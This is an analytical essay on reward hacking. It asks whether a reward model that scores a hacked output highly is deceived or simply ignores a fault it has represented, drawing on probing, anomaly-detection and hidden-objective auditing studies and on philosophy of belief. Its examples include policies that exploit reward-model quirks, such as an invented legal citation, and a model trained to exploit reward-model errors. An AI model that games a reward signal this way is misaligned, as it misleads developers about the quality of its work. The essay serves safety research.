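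So a model can contain or easily learn the information that separates real from fake success, while researchers without true labels have no reliable way to identify it. The disagreement method could be adapted to reward models, because several raters often judge the same response differently. It would work only if hacks that fool some raters leave traces in the model similar to those left by hacks that fool all of them.

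In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 models from 12 datasets and 8 base models. They trained probes on "Alice" prompts with correct labels, then tested whether the probes still tracked the truth on "Bob" prompts, where the model's output didn't.

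The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, for an AUC of about 0.79. CCS recovered 54% in that same test, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the examples, as its inventors intended.

Probes on middle layers gave the most consistent results, while those on later layers generalised less predictably. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts could still decode the truth at the last layer, with an AUC of 0.86, but a probe trained on Alice's prompts was less likely to do so. Most of the reward-model probes in earlier sections read the last layer. If reward models behave in the same way, that may be the layer where it is hardest to separate what a model represents from what it is about to output.

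However, quirky models are an easier case for probing than reward models. Each one has to compute correct answers for Alice, so training keeps the truth available in a usable form. A reward model never has to output the truth instead of the raters' approval. The probes were also trained on correct labels, so the experiment tests whether they generalise from easy questions to hard ones, but not whether they can overcome labelling errors.

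Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They ran a truth probe at every layer, combined the readings into one vector per prompt, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for Alice's easy prompts. Miao and colleagues later used the same distance with InfoRM, but the vector here traces one quantity through the network instead of describing the response at a single point, which makes it a better guide to how the model processed the prompt. The detector separated Bob's hard prompts from Alice's hard prompts with an AUC of 0.95. However, every prompt it had to flag contained the name "Bob", and real hacks don't contain a consistent trigger word.

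A larger 2025 study from EleutherAI, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, had less encouraging results. It compared many internal features and ways of scoring anomalies. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think the technique may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would need further advances.

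In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to infer it. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, the technique Nadaf adapted for reward models, both helped to recover the word. This is an easier target than a hack because the hidden information is a single word that directly shapes every hint, whereas a reward model's representation of a fault may have no effect on its score.

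More recent methods include *MechELK* (2026) and *Split Personality Training* (2026). *MechELK* uses sparse autoencoders and includes quirky models among its benchmarks. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the main one leaves out. Unlike an outside observer, this persona has direct access to the model's activations. But it is a trained reporter, so if people grade its answers, it could learn to give the answers they would have reached anyway.

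## Whether the reward model is deceived or misreads what it has represented

Calling a fault latent knowledge implies that the reward model knows about it, whereas saying that the hacked output deceived the model implies that the model believes something false. These descriptions can hardly both be right about the same fault. Possibly neither is, because a reward model has many internal states and none is identified as its belief.

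### What it takes to be deceived

A common dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe what is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Edwin Mahon objects that this is too broad, since it covers a white object that looks red in a certain light and a person who passes on an honest mistake. The traditional definition adds that the deceiver must cause the false belief on purpose and must know or believe that it is false. (Whether a policy can intend to mislead is a separate question, although Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, did train a model to exploit errors it had learned that reward models make.)

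Being deceived requires a false belief, not just ignorance. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia hasn't been deceived about it, unlike someone whom a liar has convinced that it is Riga. A reward model with no internal trace of a fault may still hold a false belief, because it gives the response a high score, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap between two scores amounts to a prediction of how often raters would prefer one response to the other. If the gymnastics summary with the triple question mark scores 2 points above an ordinary summary, the model has in effect predicted that raters would prefer it 88% of the time. That prediction is false, so it is at least a candidate for a false belief.

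Many philosophers also require the false belief to rest on evidence the deceiver supplied. In one of Mahon's examples, a man who makes someone believe in vampires by operating on his brain hasn't deceived him, but a man who does so by writing a convincing book has. Researchers who add a vector to a judge's activations are like the surgeon, whereas a policy seems more like the book's author because it affects the reward model only through text.

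Text can also change a reward model's score without giving it evidence, much as surgery on the model would. The triple question mark in the gymnastics summary is no reason to think well of the summary, and if it raises the score, it does so through an accident of training. The invented case *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, by contrast, gives a reader an apparent reason to trust the legal answer that cites it. If deception requires evidence, the legal answer is a much better candidate than the summary.

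Some research on AI systems defines belief through behaviour, which avoids talk of minds. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

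They illustrate this with a game in which S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S can see which. S chooses whether to defend or retreat, and T, who wants to attack only a weak opponent, sees that choice. S does best by always defending, and T does best by attacking only if S retreats. When S is weak, T therefore holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong. T would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak, so it counts as falsely believing that S is strong. The weak S doesn't count as believing that it is weak, even though it has observed this, because it would defend either way. On this definition, information that doesn't affect what a system does is not a belief, so a reward model with an internal sign of low quality that didn't affect the score would not count as believing that the output was poor.

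Under this definition, a reward model would believe that *Garcia* is a real case if it scored the answer as it would with a genuine citation, and scored it lower when the prompt stated that the case was invented. If the warning made no difference, the model would have no belief about the case and so couldn't be deceived about it. But a lower score alone wouldn't show that the model had understood the warning, because Xu and colleagues' judge gave lower scores after favourable notes as well as unfavourable ones.

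Strictly, a reward model may fall outside the definition. Sahbane and colleagues apply it to agents, meaning systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A reward model is trained on raters' choices, not on the effects of its scores, and its weights are normally fixed before a policy trains against it.

### When a hidden state represents a fault

Researchers who examine the model's hidden states need a test for when a state represents something. Harding proposes three criteria, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*.

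- **Information.** The hidden states carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property on unseen inputs is enough to establish this.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible, at least in principle, for a hidden state to get the property wrong.

To test whether a model uses the information about a property in its hidden state, researchers reduce that information, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model gets worse at its task. The edit has to work against every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the state. Otherwise the information might remain in a direction the researchers missed.

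The two-coordinate reward model from the worked example shows the difference between carrying information and using it. Its head was w = (0.2, 1.0), with correctness as the first coordinate and polish as the second. A good response at (1.0, 0.4) scores 0.6, and a bad one at (−1.0, 0.6) scores 0.4. Setting the correctness coordinate to zero changes the scores to 0.4 and 0.6, which reverses the ranking and shows that the model was using its information about correctness. If the head were (0, 1.0), the scores would be 0.4 and 0.6 both before and after the edit. A probe could read correctness from the hidden states just as well, but the model would not be using that information to score responses.

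Failing that test also undermines the third criterion, misrepresentation. In Harding's account, a hidden state misrepresents a property when it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a label it lacks. Suppose a feature for fabricated cases is active on a real but obscure case. If the feature lowers the score, the model has treated a genuine citation as fake, and the activation is an error. If nothing downstream depends on the feature, the activation doesn't lead the model to treat the citation as fake, and it is hard to say what would make it wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything, but keeps conditions close to Harding's information and use criteria.

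Also, if decodability were enough for belief, far too many things would have beliefs. A good enough classifier could find the fabricated case from the text alone, but that wouldn't mean the text believes the case is fabricated.

A signal at right angles to w in the final hidden state can't change the score of any response, whatever the prompt, and the score is a reward model's only output. This makes the signal different from a belief that a person isn't currently using. Most people who know the capital of Estonia go for months without needing it, but they would use the belief if someone asked. An LLM judge can also answer questions, because it can produce text other than a verdict. It might ignore an invented case when it picks the better answer and still reply correctly when asked whether the case exists. The same kind of signal could therefore count as a belief in a judge and not in a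 reward model.

### From a representation to a belief

Harding's criteria apply to what parts of a system represent, which she distinguishes from what the whole system believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a stricter standard for calling an internal state belief-like, with four requirements that a representation can each meet to varying degrees.

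Accuracy means that the decoded answers are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. It is a weak criterion because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable test set. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts in earlier work, the accuracy of some published truth probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Length was a similar confound in Mukherjee and Sitaram's judge experiments.

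Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be consistent, so rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the belief decoded from it, and negating the sentence should reverse that belief. One could check a signal for fabricated cases by moving the citation to another paragraph or a footnote, which shouldn't change the signal. The verdicts of many LLM judges fail a basic version of this requirement because they depend on which response is presented first.

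Uniformity means the same decoding method works across subjects, and the results on this are mixed. Mukherjee and Sitaram's trained probes transferred badly between benchmarks, while the directions that Maiya and colleagues found without labels were similar across datasets.

The last requirement, use, is close to Harding's. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it relied on the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is hard to test in a chatbot, because an honest model and a deceptive one would do different things with the same true belief. Use is easier to test in a reward model, because its output is one number and its task is known,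 so a belief that a response is bad should lower the score.

No published signal of low quality has met all four requirements on hacked outputs, though the closest candidates meet accuracy to some extent.

### Four views of the reward model

Even with these tests, people can disagree about what a reward model believes, if anything.

On the **score view**, the score is the model's judgement because it determines which responses the policy will produce more often, and nothing else in the model affects the policy. This fits the behavioural definition of belief. The view's weakness is that a model could never misreport its judgement, since whatever it outputs is by definition what it judged.

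On the **representation view**, the internal representation is the belief, so a model that has represented the fault is right about it but reports it badly. Part of this view has a long tradition behind it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes theories on which to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke does about fire, and notes that on these theories nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world. The view is also more natural where one internal assessment feeds several outputs. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, concurrent work by Feldhus and colleagues found something like this in LLM judges, where a shared "latent evaluator" in the middle and late layers feeds fragile branches for different answer formats. If the evaluator's assessment were sound and one branch garbled it, "reports badly" would be a fair description.

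On the **conflict view**, the model holds conflicting states and has no single belief. Herrmann and Levinstein value coherence partly because it lets us treat a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. They ask what a model really believes if it gives very different answers to two sentences that mean the same thing. It may have no definite belief.

On the **lock view**, the model has no beliefs, and a policy exploits it as a burglar picks a lock. English law has treated machines this way. A summary of *Davies v Flackett*, a 1973 case, states the principle that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind, but adds that this may not hold for the purposes of the Theft Acts. Baroness Scotland (2004) told the House of Lords that the offence of obtaining services by deception did not cover someone who gave false details to a website to get data without paying, because a machine "has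 no mind".

The lock view doesn't follow from the fact that a reward model only predicts preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar claim, that language models can't know anything because they only predict the next word, by arguing that a system's goal doesn't settle how it reaches the goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they track the truth in many areas as a by-product. A reward model might likewise track whether a case is real because that helps it predict what raters choose. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a reward model that failed all the tests above would be much more like a lock than one that passed them.

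### Four kinds of hack

The views give different verdicts depending on what the hidden states contain.

| What the model holds about the fault | Score view | Representation view | Conflict view | Lock view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decodable trace | Mistaken | Unaware of the fault | Mistaken, without conflict | No part of the lock can tell the keys apart |
| Decodable but unused | Mistaken | Right but reports badly, if an unused signal can be a belief | In conflict, on the same condition | The part exists but isn't connected to the bolt |
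| Lowers the score but is outweighed | Mistaken overall | Right about the fault, wrong about how much it matters | Pulled both ways, without contradiction | The part is connected but too weak |
| Represented, and raters would approve anyway | Right about the raters | Right about the fault and the raters | No conflict | The owner issued the key by mistake |

**No trace.** This is the only one of the four cases in which the model could be deceived about the fault in the ordinary sense, because nothing inside it indicates the fault. The case is hard to establish because, by Harding's definition, hidden states carry information if some successful probe exists, and one failed probe doesn't show that none does. Fein and colleagues' DeBERTa model, which had relied on length to pick out correct solutions, is a plausible example, but they tested only what its edited scores could distinguish, and a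 probe might find more.

When a signal of the fault can be decoded from the reward model but the model doesn't use it, the signal isn't a belief by the standards of Harding or Herrmann and Levinstein, which require use. The representation view is therefore weakest in the case that makes it attractive, where people are most tempted to say that the model knew about the fault and failed to report it. The conflict view has the same difficulty, because a state that affects nothing can't conflict with the state that drives the score in any way that changes what the model does. It is reasonable to say that the reward head "misreads" the signal, since it receives the signal and gives it no weight, but it doesn't follow that the model as a whole had noticed the fault.

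A claim that information is "unused" also needs to specify where in the model it is unused. Information may affect earlier computation without affecting the final layer, or it may reach the final layer but have no effect there because an earlier block has already used it. Editing the last layer can show only that the last step doesn't use the signal.

In the original worked example, the hacked response lost points for being wrong but gained more for its polish. The fault therefore passes the test of use, and the score partly reflects it. The model is like a teacher who notices a wrong date in an essay but still gives it the top mark for style. Most people would say that the teacher marked badly, not that the essay deceived her. She doesn't hold contradictory beliefs either, because an essay can be well written and contain an error.

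The same probably happened in the three reward models whose penalty for length, as Fein and colleagues found, had masked information about correctness.

The model may represent both that *Garcia* is invented and that raters with no legal training would like the answer. These are consistent with each other. In that case, the score matches the raters' approval, as a human simulator's answer would, and the raters hold the false belief, not the reward model.

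This verdict follows from the score view only if the score means "raters would prefer this". If it means "this is a good answer", the same score is wrong. The training loss supports the first reading because it compares scores only with raters' choices, but developers often use the score as a measure of whether the answer is good.

### The illusion that survives knowledge

A visual illusion seems to offer an analogy for a system that is right and wrong at once. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a reward model might register the fault in a hacked output somewhere internally and still give the output a high score.

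The comparison holds in one respect, in that a system can contain both an accurate state and a misleading one about the same thing without the accurate one correcting the other. So a high score doesn't prove that the reward model lacks the information that an output is low quality.

The analogy with the visual illusion breaks down because a different state is in control in each case. A person who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal, but she says and bets that they are equal, and would cut two pieces of wood to the same length. We say she isn't deceived because she acts on the accurate belief. In a reward model with an unused signal, the mistaken state sets the score and the accurate one has no effect. If someone had measured the lines but always spoke, bet and cut as if they were unequal, we would doubt that she had taken in the measurement.

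A closer human parallel would be a viewer who has to press a button within a fraction of a second. She might press "unequal" even though she knows better, but would correct herself with more time. A standard reward model never gets more time, because it computes the score in a single pass. The comparison suits LLM judges better, because they can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. If a judge noted in its reasoning that *Garcia* was invented and then rated the answer highly anyway, it would have an accurate state that governs part of its behavior. A viewer who knows about the illusion also knows that her eyes mislead her about these lines, but nothing in the experiments on reward models suggests that they similarly represent their own scores as unreliable.

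### The developer who trusts the score

One reply is that the deceived party is the developer, so it is a mistake to look for one inside the reward model. The developer sees the score rise, concludes that the policy is improving, and may release it. The developer certainly has beliefs, and this one is false but based on evidence.

Whether a hack deceives the developer depends on intention. Training rewards the policy for its score, and the developer's beliefs don't affect the update, so the false belief is a side effect. Mahon reports that philosophers who think deception must be intentional use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, intentionally or not. By that usage, an ordinary hack misleads the developer but doesn't deceive them.

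The reply is right that this is where the harm occurs, but it doesn't answer the question about hidden states. When a faulty thermometer misleads a nurse, someone still has to find out whether the sensor or the display is broken. The developer is equally misled in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where raters would approve of the output, the score is accurate as a forecast of approval, but a developer who takes it as a measure of quality repeats the raters' mistake.

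### What the answer changes in practice

In the consultation that Scotland announced, the government proposed a new offence of obtaining services dishonestly, which is based on the person's conduct and doesn't require a deceived victim. It did not try to settle whether machines have minds. Developers can be similarly practical, because the repair depends on which of the four cases they face and hardly at all on whether they think the reward model was deceived or misread what it had represented.

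If the information is missing in the reward model's representations, a new reward head can't supply it. The model needs better training, which could mean preference pairs that differ mainly in the fault, or a stronger language model to start from.

If the information is present but unused, a better read-out may be enough, and developers can get one by retraining or editing the head or by adding a probe. This takes less compute than retraining the whole model and sometimes works better, as it did for one of the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned. They also note that none of their claims depends on the judge having used the signal, because acting on a decodable signal can improve results either way. A developer who wants a better score therefore doesn't need to settle whether the model believed anything.

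When the reward model penalizes a fault but other features outweigh the penalty, the read-out also needs to change, though adding a detector for the fault may not be the best way to change it. The model may be rewarding something else too much, such as polish. Reducing that reward would also help with other faults that polish outweighs, whereas a larger penalty for fabricated cases would help only with fabricated cases.

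If raters would approve of the response, collecting more data from the same raters or fitting a read-out to their choices will not help, because both would reproduce their mistake. The developer needs raters who can see the fault, such as lawyers for legal answers, or raters with more time and a way to check citations.

The philosophical tests are useful in practice for predicting how far a read-out can be trusted. A signal that is merely decodable may depend on some quirk of the dataset, so a developer has no reason to expect it to work on a new kind of hack. Herrmann and Levinstein value uniformity because it would let researchers decode a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer. A policy under optimisation keeps producing faults that nobody has labelled, so a developer who plans to rely on an internal signal during training should care more about its coherence and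 uniformity than about its accuracy on the original test set.
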